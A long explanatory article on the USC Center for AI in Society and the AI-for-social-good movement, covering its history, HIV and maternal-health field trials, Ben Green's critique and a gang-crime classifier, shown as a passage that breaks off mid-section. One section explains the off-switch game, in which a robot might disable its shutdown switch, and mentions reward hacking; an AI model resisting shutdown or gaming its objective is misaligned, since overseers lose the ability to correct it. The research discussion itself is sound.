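# The USC Center for AI in Society and the AI-for-social-good movement

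## How the center and the movement began, and where they stand beside AI ethics and AI safety

The USC Center for AI in Society (CAIS) is a research center at the University of Southern California in Los Angeles, run jointly by the Viterbi School of Engineering and the Suzanne Dworak-Peck School of Social Work. Its members apply artificial intelligence to problems such as homelessness, HIV, suicide and the loss of wildlife, often alongside agencies and charities that already work on them. The center opened in 2016, as a wider movement was forming under the name "AI for social good", a label for research and projects that apply AI to areas such as health, poverty, homelessness and conservation. The movement now has its own tracks at large AI conferences and programs at companies such as Google. Its critics object to the label, the practice or both. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco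 nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, is a separate organization with the same initials.

### How CAIS began

In October 2013 the two schools held an event for social work faculty interested in technology and engineers interested in social problems. According to USC CAIS's own history, Eric Rice, a social work researcher, and Milind Tambe, a computer scientist, met there and found that they were both studying how influence spreads through social networks.

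Tambe came to the subject from security. His group had written algorithms that randomized the patrols of park rangers looking for poachers, and had applied similar methods at Los Angeles International Airport and for federal air marshals, according to Tillmann (2016), in *AI For A Better Tomorrow*. A defender with few patrols cannot cover every target, and an attacker who watches a fixed routine will find its gaps. The software therefore uses game theory to compute a random schedule that covers the most valuable targets most often.

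Tambe's work with Rice addressed HIV among homeless young people in Los Angeles. An agency can train only a handful of them as peer leaders, who pass health advice on to the rest of the group. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing them influence maximization, which means finding a fixed number *k* of people in a network from whom a message will reach the most others on average. The *k* most popular people can be a poor choice because they may all have the same friends. Nobody has a full map of who knows whom among homeless youth, so Rice and Tambe's algorithm revised its choices as fieldwork revealed new friendships. Tambe reported positive early results in 2016, years before the results of the full trial came out.

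The provost and the deans of the two schools approved the center that fall, and CAIS dates its founding to September 2016. About 80 people came to the launch on October 5. The first team had seven scholars, four from engineering and three from social work. The two schools and the provost's office provided seed money, and the founders expected the rest to come from federal and state grants. Accounts from USC differ on how new the center was. Tillmann called it one of the first university institutes for AI as a force for good, and the engineering dean thought it "likely the first one of its kind". The center itself now makes the narrowest and most believable claim, that it was the first in the world to pair AI with social work.

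In a later profile by USC CAIS, Rice said he wanted computer science and social work to work as equals, hoping they would come up with something neither would have tried alone. He wanted more than computer scientists teaming up with a charity, or social work researchers running off-the-shelf machine learning tools. Phebe Vayanos, an engineer on the founding team, said the center stands out because its researchers take a method all the way from the lab to the field, which few groups do.

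### The center since Tambe left

Tambe stayed three years, then moved to Harvard in 2019 and took over its Center for Research on Computation and Society, according to Harvard CRCS's *Milind Tambe joins CRCS as Faculty Director* (2019). He also became director of "AI for Social Good" at Google Research India, as Harvard Kennedy School's *Milind Tambe* notes. The Harvard center closed in 2025 after two decades. In *CRCS closes after 20 years*, Tambe (2025) thanked its staff and partners and predicted that the work would continue elsewhere.

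The work at USC continued. Bistra Dilkina, a computer scientist who works on conservation and disaster planning, became co-director in September 2020 (Ballon, 2020, *Bistra Dilkina Named CAIS Co-Director*), and Vayanos later joined her. By April 2026 the third director was John Blosnich, a social work professor who studies suicide prevention (Tang, 2026, *USC Researchers Presented Ways to use AI for Social Good at ShowCAIS*), though the engineering school's directory (USC Viterbi, 2016, *Centers and Institutes*) still listed Rice in that position after an update in August 2026. USC CAIS now sorts its projects into seven areas: homelessness, suicide prevention, substance abuse, conservation, health and well-being, disaster planning, and "fairness, equity and bias". Members of its undergraduate branch, CAIS++, have trained a translation model for Muisca, an extinct indigenous language of Colombia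 (Jones, *AI's positive impacts*).

The center's tenth annual symposium, on March 27, 2026, drew more than 200 people. Much of the day was about suicide among soldiers and veterans. One proposal was to have language models read the written reports on suicides and violent deaths. People who label these reports by hand tire of the grim material and become inconsistent, and they can miss early signs that appeared outside any clinic. Tang describes hopes for this work but gives no results. The student prizes went to more finished work, including a forecast of child malnutrition in Kenya, a method for placing wildlife sensors, and a study of how different communities judge respect in police body-camera footage.

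### From a Washington workshop to conference tracks

The movement held its first large public meeting three months before CAIS existed. On June 7, 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a workshop on AI for social good in Washington, one of five around the country meant to get people talking about AI. The office's partners were the Computing Community Consortium, which plans research directions for American computer science, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. The office had asked Tambe to lead the workshop. Participants discussed cities, health, the environment and public welfare.

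*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017) describes the day, and its examples give a fair idea of what the builders had in mind. In Pittsburgh, traffic lights that adjusted to approaching cars in real time cut travel times by 25% and emissions by 21%. These figures come from the research group that built the system, and the group's leader co-wrote the report. In another example, Tambe's anti-poaching software learned from past records where poachers tend to strike, then planned ranger patrols against that pattern rather than against a perfectly rational opponent.

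A three-day symposium followed at Stanford in March 2017, as part of AAAI's spring series. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Barbara Grosz of Harvard headed the list of thirteen organizers, which also included Tambe and two others from USC. All five members of the separate program committee were from USC. According to the program in the Computing Community Consortium's *AAAI Symposium on AI for Social Good*, Carla Gomes and Henry Kautz gave the opening talks on sustainability and public health, and Rice shared the next session, on the social sciences, with Sharad Goel of Stanford. The organizers wanted to show systems already in use and to learn what goes wrong when systems move from the lab into use. They also wanted methods that could cope with changing conditions and with mistakes in execution. Participants started with AI and looked for uses for it, splitting into working groups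 to find social problems that AI researchers had ignored.

Researchers then brought AI for social good to the big machine learning conferences, holding workshops at NeurIPS in December 2018, ICLR in May 2019 and ICML that June. In December 2019, NeurIPS's *Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good* merged three groups that had met separately: people who build applications, applied ethicists and policy researchers. Its organizers named three problems: researchers had few incentives or venues for work whose main result is social, systems in use often had unintended bad effects, and there was little agreement on what public policy would bring out the good and limit the harm. Ben Green, who became the movement's best-known critic, presented his critique at this workshop.

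Conference organizers have done the most about the shortage of venues. A paper in a conference's main proceedings counts for far more in an academic career than a workshop paper, so a permanent track makes it easier for young researchers to choose this work. AAAI now runs a special track on AI for social impact with its own standards. One of its two organizers, Bryan Wilder, helped run the Stanford symposium while at USC. In the call for its 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) explained that the effort behind such papers often goes into gathering data, framing the problem with outside experts, or testing in the field, and that reviewers should reward this. Reviewers score papers on six criteria, including the importance of the problem, knowledge of the literature outside computer science, and promise of real-world effect. A paper need not score high on all six, so it can be accepted on its promise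 without a field test.

IJCAI, the other large general AI conference, is stricter about partners. Its 2026 *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* required authors to name their outside partners and describe each one's role. Organizers said they would reject papers before review if this information was missing. Partners were to be "active shapers" of the work. The call's examples of partners are mainly government agencies, nonprofits and research institutions, which may or may not represent the people a system will affect.

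### How much the field has grown

Papers in this field are hard to count because the field has no settled definition. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) acknowledged this in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* and instead used a list of eight areas, including healthcare, transportation, agriculture and public safety. They searched the proceedings of several AI and computing conferences from 2008 to 2019 and ended up with 1,176 papers. The yearly number rose from 18 to 246.

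Some of that rise comes from how the papers were counted. At three of the conferences, the authors searched only sections with titles such as "Applications" or "AI for Social Impact", so the count rose whenever a conference added such a section. AI research as a whole was also growing. Still, these two factors are unlikely to account for all of a nearly fourteenfold increase.

Healthcare made up 32% of the papers in 2019, while agriculture, education, and social care and urban planning had the smallest literatures throughout. Shi and colleagues attribute this largely to data. Hospitals and traffic systems produce electronic records that an algorithm can use directly, but social care produces interviews and questionnaires. This suggests that researchers chose subjects with usable data, not necessarily those with the greatest need. CAIS, which worked with homeless youth whose friendship networks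 were only partly known, had chosen one of the neglected subjects.

More recent figures are incomplete. Submissions to AAAI's conference nearly doubled, from 15,532 for 2025 to 30,948 for 2026, and the main track accepted about 17.5%, as AAAI (2026) reported at the opening ceremony. Those totals do not show the social impact track separately. Its accepted papers fill most of two volumes of the proceedings. The contents list from AAAI (2026) shows 74 of them in the second volume, where first authors run alphabetically from Lu to Zhou, so the whole track probably published well over a hundred papers, compared with 246 for all the conferences in the 2019 count. According to IJCAI, social good papers filled eight sessions at its 2025 conference in Montreal and two more at a satellite meeting in Guangzhou. The movement has clearly kept growing in absolute terms, but I would not assume it has grown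 as a share of AI research, because total submissions to AAAI nearly doubled in a year.

### Beside AI ethics and AI safety

Two other communities, AI ethics and AI safety, are also concerned with how AI affects people. AI ethics is the study of harms and injustices from AI systems, such as bias, surveillance and lack of accountability. AI safety is work to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Its standard problems include reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended, and scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check.

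Suppose a city uses software to rank homeless people for scarce housing, a kind of problem Rice and Vayanos have worked on. A social-good researcher wants to know whether the ranking leads to more people staying housed. Someone in AI ethics asks whether it pushes one racial group down the list, who chose the goal, and how a person can appeal. A safety researcher asks whether the score the software maximizes matches what the city wants, and whether the software will still work as intended when conditions change. These questions overlap heavily for a housing list, but they diverge for a general-purpose system that might resist correction.

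USC introduced its center by contrasting it with the fears that drive AI safety. Tillmann's article opened with the prospect of mass unemployment and robots subjugating humanity, then reported Tambe's view that such "dystopian visions" are misguided because AI has far more potential for good than for evil. In its call for the Stanford symposium, AAAI similarly complained of "media-fueled concerns" that overlook AI's benefits. Hager and colleagues were more careful, calling work on future ethical and safety problems legitimate and asking only that people not forget AI's near-term benefits.

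In the same year Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which started instead from the problem of how to make AI provably beneficial. The two positions are logically compatible, because AI could do far more good than harm and still include some systems that nobody can control. But the founders disagreed about what a good researcher should work on for the next ten years.

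AI for social good and AI safety shared a program in February 2017, at AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*. Tambe gave an invited talk on AI for social good, and the next item was a paper by Russell and his Berkeley colleagues on the off switch. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot does not know the action's value to the person, *U*, which may be negative. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows *U* and allows the action only when it is positive, then waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] on average, which is never less than the better of the other two options, max(E[*U*], 0). A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. The argument weakens if the robot becomes certain or the person makes mistakes. Russell's group could show this with mathematics alone,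 a different method from that of Rice and Tambe, who had to find out whether young people in Los Angeles would take an HIV test.

CAIS began on university funds and government grants, while Russell's center began with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism. People in that movement try to find where money and effort do the most good, and much of AI safety got its priorities from them.

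The boundary between AI for social good and AI ethics has become hard to find. In 2020 Shi and colleagues left fairness and accountability out of their survey as "second-order problems" about AI solutions, though they called them critical. Since then IJCAI has included ethics, fairness and bias among the themes of its social good track, and at least eight of the 74 papers in AAAI's second volume have titles about fairness, social bias or discrimination. One of the CAIS associate directors came to the center through research on bias in language models, according to USC CAIS. The movement overlaps less with AI safety. At AAAI's 2026 conference, alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and social impact had separate special tracks. In 2016 the center defined itself against worries about safety, but a poster prize at its 2026 symposium went to Jaspreet Ranjit for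 work on safety failures that appear only over several turns of a mental health conversation with a language model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers stayed within one field. They labeled 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and mapped co-authorship. Of these papers, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 covered both. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields.

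That last number is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. When Roytburg and Miller kept the same network but assigned the labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people to connect them, whatever the subject. A better sign of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% under random labels. Even so, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had some work on both sides. I read this as a real divide, but more porous than their word "schism" suggests. They did not treat AI for social good as a third group, so its distance from the other two remains unmeasured.

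Each community has a serious reason for putting its own work first. People in AI ethics point out that the harms they study are already happening, mostly to those with the least power to object, and that focusing on hypothetical disasters delays justice for them. Safety researchers answer that if a very capable system escapes control, the failure may be irreversible, so the work has to start before there is evidence of the danger. According to Roytburg and Miller, they also complain that calls for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on. Social-good builders argue that delay harms people too, though that harm goes unstudied. If a tool that chooses better peer leaders would get more homeless young people tested for HIV, leaving it in the lab means more infections.

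Much of this quarrel rests on the assumption that what one community gains, another loses. That is doubtful for money, since a public health grant for homeless youth would hardly have gone to a proof about off switches, and Open Philanthropy's gift to Berkeley would not have paid for social workers in Los Angeles. The assumption is more plausible for talent, because a doctoral student in machine learning can choose any of the three fields.

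## The case for building: field tests by the USC center and Google

A drop-in center for homeless youth can train only a handful of peer leaders, and a charity's health workers can phone only a few hundred women a week, while thousands could use the help. Builders argue that AI can make that help go further by working out who should get it first, provided that researchers begin with a problem their partner already has and then test the result in the field. After five years of work with an Indian charity, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decisions and Deployment* that the future of AI for social good lies in "optimising the allocation of human effort". In their account, the software draws up the schedule, and the health worker brings empathy and knowledge of local culture.

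### How CHANGE chooses peer leaders

CHANGE, the USC team's system for picking peer leaders among homeless youth, needs only part of the friendship network. Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV*. The team picks a young person at random and asks about their friends, then interviews one of those friends, also picked at random, and repeats this until it has interviewed about 20% of the group. People with many friends are more likely to be named as a friend, so the second interview tends to reach someone well connected.

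The next step is to choose the leaders. CHANGE assumes that each informed youth has one chance to pass the message to each contact and succeeds with probability *p*. Nobody knows *p* for conversations about HIV among homeless youth, and no data exist from which to estimate it. The algorithm therefore looks for leaders who would do well whatever *p* turns out to be:

max over |*S*| ≤ *k* of [ min over *p* in *U* of *f*(*S*, *p*) / OPT(*p*) ]

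*S* is a set of leaders, |*S*| is its size, and *k* is the number the agency can train. *U* is a grid of possible values of *p* between 0 and 1. *f*(*S*, *p*) is the number of youth the leaders would inform on average, and OPT(*p*) is the highest average that any *k* leaders could achieve at that *p*. The fraction is the share of the best possible result that *S* achieves. The algorithm looks for the set of leaders whose lowest share across all values of *p* in *U* is highest. Its answer is approximate, with a mathematical guarantee on how far off it can be.

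Suppose ten youth form two groups, one of six and one of four. Each youth is friends with everyone in their own group and nobody in the other, and the agency can train two leaders. The six youth in the larger group are the most popular, with five friends each. Let *p* be 0.5, and assume at first that only the leaders pass the message on. If both leaders come from the larger group, each of the other four members hears the message with probability 0.75, so an average of 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 5 youth know it. Choosing one leader from each group raises the average to 3.5 + 2.5 = 6. If everyone who hears the message also passes it on, as CHANGE assumes, the gap widens to about 5.8 youth against 8.9. As *p* approaches 1, the two popular leaders still reach only six of the ten youth, or 60% of the best possible result.

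Finally, many invited youth do not come to the training. CHANGE assumes that half will attend, and it picks leaders in several rounds, each time accounting for who actually came.

The team arrived at this design through pilots. The first, described in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016), used a Facebook app to find out who knew whom among 62 youth. Nine others refused to join, mostly because they did not want to share their Facebook information. An earlier algorithm chose 24 leaders, of whom staff reached 16 and trained 11. Among the 38 youth who completed every survey, recent HIV testing rose from 57.9% to 76.3% over three months, but there was no comparison group. The team then ran a comparison group of 55 youth at a drop-in center, with the most popular youth as leaders. *Piloting the use of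 artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that testing rose by 18.8% with the algorithm's leaders and 8.1% with the popular ones.

Those early algorithms needed data on everyone, which few agencies had the resources to collect. In the pilot of CHANGE, described in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018) surveyed 18% of the youth and reached just as many as the earlier algorithms had. For builders, this is the practical argument for simplicity and for piloting. A drop-in center might really use a method that needs about a fifth of the interviews, and the team could learn that only by trying it in one.

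### The trial in Los Angeles

The full trial ran from September 2016 to October 2018 with 713 youth aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centers. Each center went through three arms, at least six months apart so that new youth could replace earlier ones, for nine deployments in all. In one arm CHANGE picked the peer leaders, in another the team trained the most popular youth, and the control arm had only the usual services, including condoms and weekly mobile HIV testing. Leaders made up 20% of the youth in the first two arms. They had four hours of training and seven weekly check-ins, and were asked to promote condoms and regular testing. All the results were self-reported by the youth.

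| Outcome | Peer leaders | Start | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| | Most popular | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| | None (control) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| HIV test in past six months | CHANGE | 74% | 82% | 75% |
| | Most popular | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| | None (control) | 72% | 81% | 83% |

The best result was for anal sex without a condom. In *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020) compared the trend in each arm with the trend in the control arm, where an odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of condomless sex fell faster than among the controls. The ratio was 0.69 when CHANGE chose the leaders (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98) and 0.80 when they were chosen for their popularity, the standard method (0.55 to 1.17). Because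 only the first interval excludes 1, the team concluded that CHANGE chose leaders better.

That conclusion does not follow, because one method can differ significantly from a control group and another not, even when the two barely differ from each other. Here the intervals overlap almost entirely. Dividing 0.69 by 0.80 gives 0.86, a modest advantage that is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The main results table compares each method only with the control group. By the third month, condomless anal sex had fallen by about the same number of percentage points in both arms with leaders.

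The journal version adds a direct comparison, in which the odds fell further from the start to the first month with CHANGE than with popular leaders (odds ratio 0.43, 0.19 to 0.97). This is better evidence, and speed matters when youth move on within weeks. But the team ran this comparison after the main analysis, for one outcome over one period, and the upper limit is just below 1. The first popularity group, 54 of the 209 youth in that arm, also answered a differently worded question. It counted anyone who used condoms less than "almost always", while everyone else reported only on their last encounter with each recent partner.

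The study's design is another reason for doubt. The team assigned whole networks rather than individual youth, three to each arm, because friends in different arms would have passed the messages to each other. With so few networks, one unusual group of friends could shift the result. The arms also differed from the start, with 40% of the CHANGE youth sleeping on the street, against 26% of those in the popularity arm. The analysis adjusted for measured differences like this one, but could not account for whatever else changed at a center between deployments. A quarter of the youth missed both follow-up surveys, and those in the popularity arm were more likely to miss them than the controls.

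HIV testing, the main aim of the first pilot, did not improve relative to the control group. It rose in all three arms at one month, and after three months the control arm had the highest rate. The odds ratio for the trend with CHANGE was 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12), slightly in the wrong direction. The peer leaders did test more often, but there is no sign that their friends did. Rice and colleagues suspected that merely asking youth about HIV tests had prompted some to take one. The first pilot could not rule this out, and its gain in testing now looks much less impressive.

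The trial is decent evidence that a peer-leader program built around CHANGE reduced one kind of risky sex, but weak evidence that the algorithm was responsible. CHANGE might still be worth using even if it works only as well as choosing the most popular youth, because ranking youth by their number of friends requires interviewing all of them. In the journal version, Rice and colleagues planned to put the algorithm online free for any agency, and thought agencies might need more research on how to adopt it. The team has since turned to related problems, including violence among homeless youth, for which it has piloted a similar program.

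### Google's program and the calls to mothers in India

Google launched its AI for Social Good program in 2018. The program combined the company's own research with a grant competition, the AI Impact Challenge, which awarded $25 million to 20 organizations in 2019. Google also paired academics with nonprofits, to give the researchers real problems to work on and the nonprofits technical help they could not otherwise afford. Critics say the company uses such programs to gain goodwill.

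One partner was ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that phones pregnant women and new mothers each week with a recorded health message of a minute or two, until the child's first birthday. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can call women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but they have time to reach only a small share. Tambe and his colleagues at Google Research India set out to choose which women the health workers should call.

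Their first attempt predicted which women would drop out, but it flagged too many to call and didn't rank them from week to week. Mate, Madaan and colleagues worked further with ARMMAN and then turned to the restless multi-armed bandit, a model from operations research, in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). In this model, a planner with limited resources chooses which of many "arms" to act on, and the arms keep changing even when left alone. Here each arm is a woman, who counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model takes as input the probability that she will be engaged next week, given whether she is engaged now and whether a health worker calls.

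Few women had received a call, so the team had little data on the effect of calls. It sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls, then pooled the data within each cluster. It assigned each new woman to a cluster based on enrollment details such as her age, her income and who owned the phone.

The software then gives each woman a priority score called the Whittle index. The calculation assumes that the planner earns a hypothetical bonus λ for each week a woman is not called. *Q* is her expected future listening plus any bonuses, with later weeks counting less, and her index is the smallest λ at which *Q*(call) = *Q*(no call). The index is high for a woman who will probably start listening again only if someone phones, and low for one who would soon do so anyway. Each week the health workers call the women with the highest scores. Women in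 the same cluster and state share a score, so there are only 80 scores to precompute, and a nonprofit with little computing power can look them up. The method favors women whom a call is likely to sway, who may not be the women in greatest need.

The first field study began in April 2021 and ran for seven weeks with 23,003 women in three random groups. In the first group, ARMMAN called only women who requested a call. In the other two, health workers called about 225 women a week, chosen by the software in one group and taken in order of enrollment in the other. Each week, Mate and colleagues counted how many fewer women were engaged than at the start, and they added up these "engagement drops" over the study. The first group had 1,944. The group with calls chosen by the software had 622 fewer, a 32.0% reduction (p = 0.044), while the group with calls in order of enrollment had 101 fewer,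 a 5.2% reduction (p = 0.740).

That is one extra week of listening for every two or three calls made from the software's list. The comparison between the two calling groups matters most for the builders, because ARMMAN could have made the calls without AI. The software's group had 28.3% fewer drops than the other, but with p = 0.098 this misses the usual 5% threshold. Part of the problem is that even large trials of this kind are noisy, as Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*. Most women get no call under either method, so changes in their listening add noise without helping researchers tell which method is better.

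*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two more tests of comparable or larger size, one of 44,000 women in January 2022 and one of 15,000 that May. The software did not prevent a significant number of drops compared with no calls in either test. ARMMAN began using the system weekly in April 2022, between the two tests. The five-year review by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues presents the successful trials but gives no results for these two.

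The team's predictions of women's behavior were more accurate in May 2022 than in the successful 2021 study, yet the calls achieved less. Most prediction errors make no difference to who gets called, while a small error near the top of the list can waste a call. The team therefore adopted decision-focused learning, which trains the model on how much listening its schedule would produce instead of on how closely it predicts each woman's behavior. In a further trial, with 9,000 women and six weeks of calls, the new method cut engagement drops by 31% compared with no calls, and the old one by 10%. This is good evidence for the new method over the old, but the trial didn't compare either with calling women in order of enrollment. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) re-analyzed a trial of two scheduling methods at ARMMAN over 25 weeks and found signs of long-lasting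 benefits.

### From listening to health

Listening is useful only if it changes what women know or do. ARMMAN's earlier evaluations had linked regular listening to better health for mothers and babies, but had not shown that the software's calls improved health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) reported better health knowledge among the women chosen for calls, though the team later acknowledged that the study had not established statistical significance.

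*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, with 34,453 women. The team randomly split them into a group eligible for calls and a control group, then ran the software on both. This let the team compare the women the software chose in the eligible group with those it would have chosen in the control group. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to later asked 23 questions about health. They tried to reach 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews.

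On a scale from 0 to 1, women who had received a call scored higher on average than the controls for still taking calcium after the birth (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041), still taking iron (0.283 against 0.234, p = 0.098) and knowing the baby's birth weight (0.836 against 0.766, p = 0.008). Dasgupta and colleagues describe the gains as statistically significant, but the iron result meets only a looser threshold of 10%. With 23 questions, about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. None of the three results meets the threshold of about 0.002 that a strict correction for this would set.

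The choice of whom to interview also favored the calls. The team included women in the first group only if they had answered the health worker's call, but it could not apply that filter to controls, whom nobody had called. Women who pick up the phone may be easier to reach and more attentive to health advice. Everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey call, and the team matched the two groups on the Whittle index. Both facts should reduce this bias but not remove it. The comparison also has no group of women chosen for calls without AI, so any benefit could come from the health workers' calls themselves.

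The project ended in the summer of 2025, after the system had served more than 350,000 mothers. By then, its Google researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and related research on maternal care had begun in Uganda. Verma and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure a program's effects beyond what is easy to count, such as minutes of listening. Their own evidence extends to women's reports of the pills they take, but does not yet show fewer illnesses or deaths among mothers and babies.

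## The political critique: Ben Green and the gang-crime classifier

In their field tests, the builders compared an algorithm's choices with those a charity would have made anyway, or with no program at all. Ben Green objects that this comparison comes too late, because by then someone has already decided that better choices are what people need. Green, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, brought this critique to the movement's workshop at NeurIPS in December 2019, in a paper called *"Good" isn't good enough*. He makes the full argument in a long essay, *Data Science as Political Action* (2018), which he revised until at least 2020.

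The movement gave critics like Green a platform. Luke Stark, who studies ethics codes in computing, gave a keynote titled *AI for Whose Social Good?* at the 2019 ICML workshop, and the NeurIPS organizers explicitly invited dissent at a panel called *Towards a Social Good?* According to Green, when two panelists at the NeurIPS workshop described harm that AI had done to communities of color, several computer scientists in the audience objected that nobody can know what research will lead to or stop others from misusing it.

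### From "good" to the greedy algorithm

Green begins by arguing that researchers in the field rarely define "good" and rely instead on a rough sense that crime and poverty are bad. As a result, the same label covers projects with opposing aims, such as tools to hold police accountable and tools to help police investigate crimes. Green wants researchers to state their own definitions so that others can dispute them, rather than adopt a single official one. He credits one group, Mechanism Design for Social Good, with doing this. Its stated aim is to improve access to opportunity for people who have historically had little.

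A builder could answer that a project needs only a clear goal of its own, such as fewer HIV infections. That is a good answer when the people affected share the goal, but a poor one for policing, because people in the same neighborhood may disagree about what the police should do.

Green argues that researchers who try to stay neutral in such disputes by taking a system's goals as given help to keep those goals in place. Employers who illegally withhold wages take more than all other thieves combined, he notes, but police seldom pursue them, so discussions of software that predicts crime leave wage theft out. He also cites the traffic engineers of the 1920s, who timed signals to keep cars moving, assumed that this benefited everyone, and helped drive pedestrians off the streets. One could also ask whose time the engineers counted when they designed Pittsburgh's adaptive traffic lights, a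 showpiece of the 2016 workshop in Washington.

Green then compares the field's strategy to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that brings the biggest immediate improvement. Such an algorithm climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, a "local maximum", even if another hill is much higher. In the same way, data scientists help an institution do its present job a little better, but a much better outcome might require changing what the institution does.

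Data scientists often accept greedy algorithms for complex optimization problems, and with good reason, although Green writes that they never would. In the textbook version of influence maximization, an agency can pick peer leaders one at a time, always adding whoever raises the expected audience most. This method guarantees an expected audience at least 63% as large as the best possible. The guarantee holds because adding a leader never shrinks the audience, and no leader adds more to it because others were chosen first. Social reforms may break both conditions, since one reform can reduce support for the next, and some reforms work only in combination. Green's analogy therefore depends on evidence that political reforms interact in these ways.

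His practical demand does not depend on the analogy. He argues that researchers should compare an algorithm with the status quo and with other possible reforms, including those that use no technology. For the calls to mothers in India, that might mean testing the scheduling software against spending the same money on more health workers. The trials there compared different ways of choosing whom to call.

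### Two answers to cash bail

Green borrows the distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms from the social philosopher André Gorz. Reformist reforms are changes that fit within an existing system and its goals. Non-reformist reforms are based on what people need, whether or not the present system has room for it. Either kind can be a small step.

Green's main example is bail. Many American courts make defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial, which keeps poor people locked up. Data scientists, senators and some defense organizations proposed using risk assessments instead. Software would estimate how likely each defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, and courts would use the score to decide whom to detain. Green considers this a reformist reform because it keeps pretrial detention and changes only how courts select people for it. His non-reformist alternative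 is to end both cash bail and pretrial detention. He fears that even an accurate and fair score would make detention look more legitimate and let officials take credit for reform while blocking larger changes.

Green cites two polls from 2018 to show that his alternative is achievable. In New York, 71% of voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. Nationwide, 46% supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. Neither poll covers ending pretrial detention for everyone, so they show support only for measures well short of his proposal.

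Green's evidence that small reforms block larger ones is thin. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups urged courts to end money bail and release most defendants without using risk assessments. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted the tools, declared that they could no longer be part of the solution. These statements show that people who knew the subject well had come to share Green's view, but not that places with risk assessments were slower to make bigger changes. The institute's reversal might even count against him, since years of backing the small reform did not stop it from turning to a larger one. A proper test, which Green does not report, would follow similar counties with and without the software for several years and record how many people each held before trial and what laws followed.

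### How the gang-crime classifier works

Green's main example comes from CAIS, which he calls "emblematic" of how projects labeled as social good can cause harm. The center introduced its project on "adversarial groups" by mentioning ISIS before turning to street gangs. In February 2018 the project's researchers presented its first paper at a new conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. They had built a neural network to classify violent crimes as gang-related or not. The team included Tambe and Vayanos of CAIS and Jeffrey Brantingham, a UCLA anthropologist who had co-founded PredPol, which sells crime predictions to police.

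In *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*, Seo, Chan and colleagues used Los Angeles police records of about 68,000 homicides, robberies and aggravated assaults from 2014 to 2016. Officers in the gang division had labeled about 16% of these crimes as gang-related. Police usually apply the label if there is any evidence that a suspect or victim belongs to a gang, or if the crime is consistent with gang activity. By that standard, a robbery could count as a gang crime because the victim was a gang member. Seo and colleagues acknowledged that a yes-or-no label cannot capture the distinction criminologists make between crimes committed in support of a gang and crimes that merely involve a member.

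The network uses five pieces of information: the gang territory where the crime took place, the type of place, the main weapon, the number of suspects, and the police narrative. The narrative is a strong clue but takes time to collect, so the team wanted a classifier that could work without one. The software represents each narrative as 300 numbers by averaging the numbers that stand for its words. During training, part of the network learns to predict these numbers from the other four facts. It condenses the facts into ten numbers, with some random noise, and expands these into 300. When a new crime has no narrative, the classifier uses the predicted numbers instead.

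The network writes no words, although The Verge's *A pioneer in predictive policing is starting a troubling new project* likened its output to an algorithmically written crime report. The substitute comes entirely from the other four facts and random noise, so it cannot add information about the crime itself. It reflects only what the narratives of similar crimes were like in the past.

On the 2016 crimes, the network achieved an AUROC of 0.854 without the narrative. That is the chance that it scores a random gang-labeled crime above a random crime without the label, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary neural network scored 0.791, but the comparison was unfair because that network had trained with narratives and then received zeros in their place during testing. Seo and colleagues did not report the natural alternative, a network trained on the other four facts alone. A version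 of their own system that filled in the narrative by a simpler method scored 0.802.

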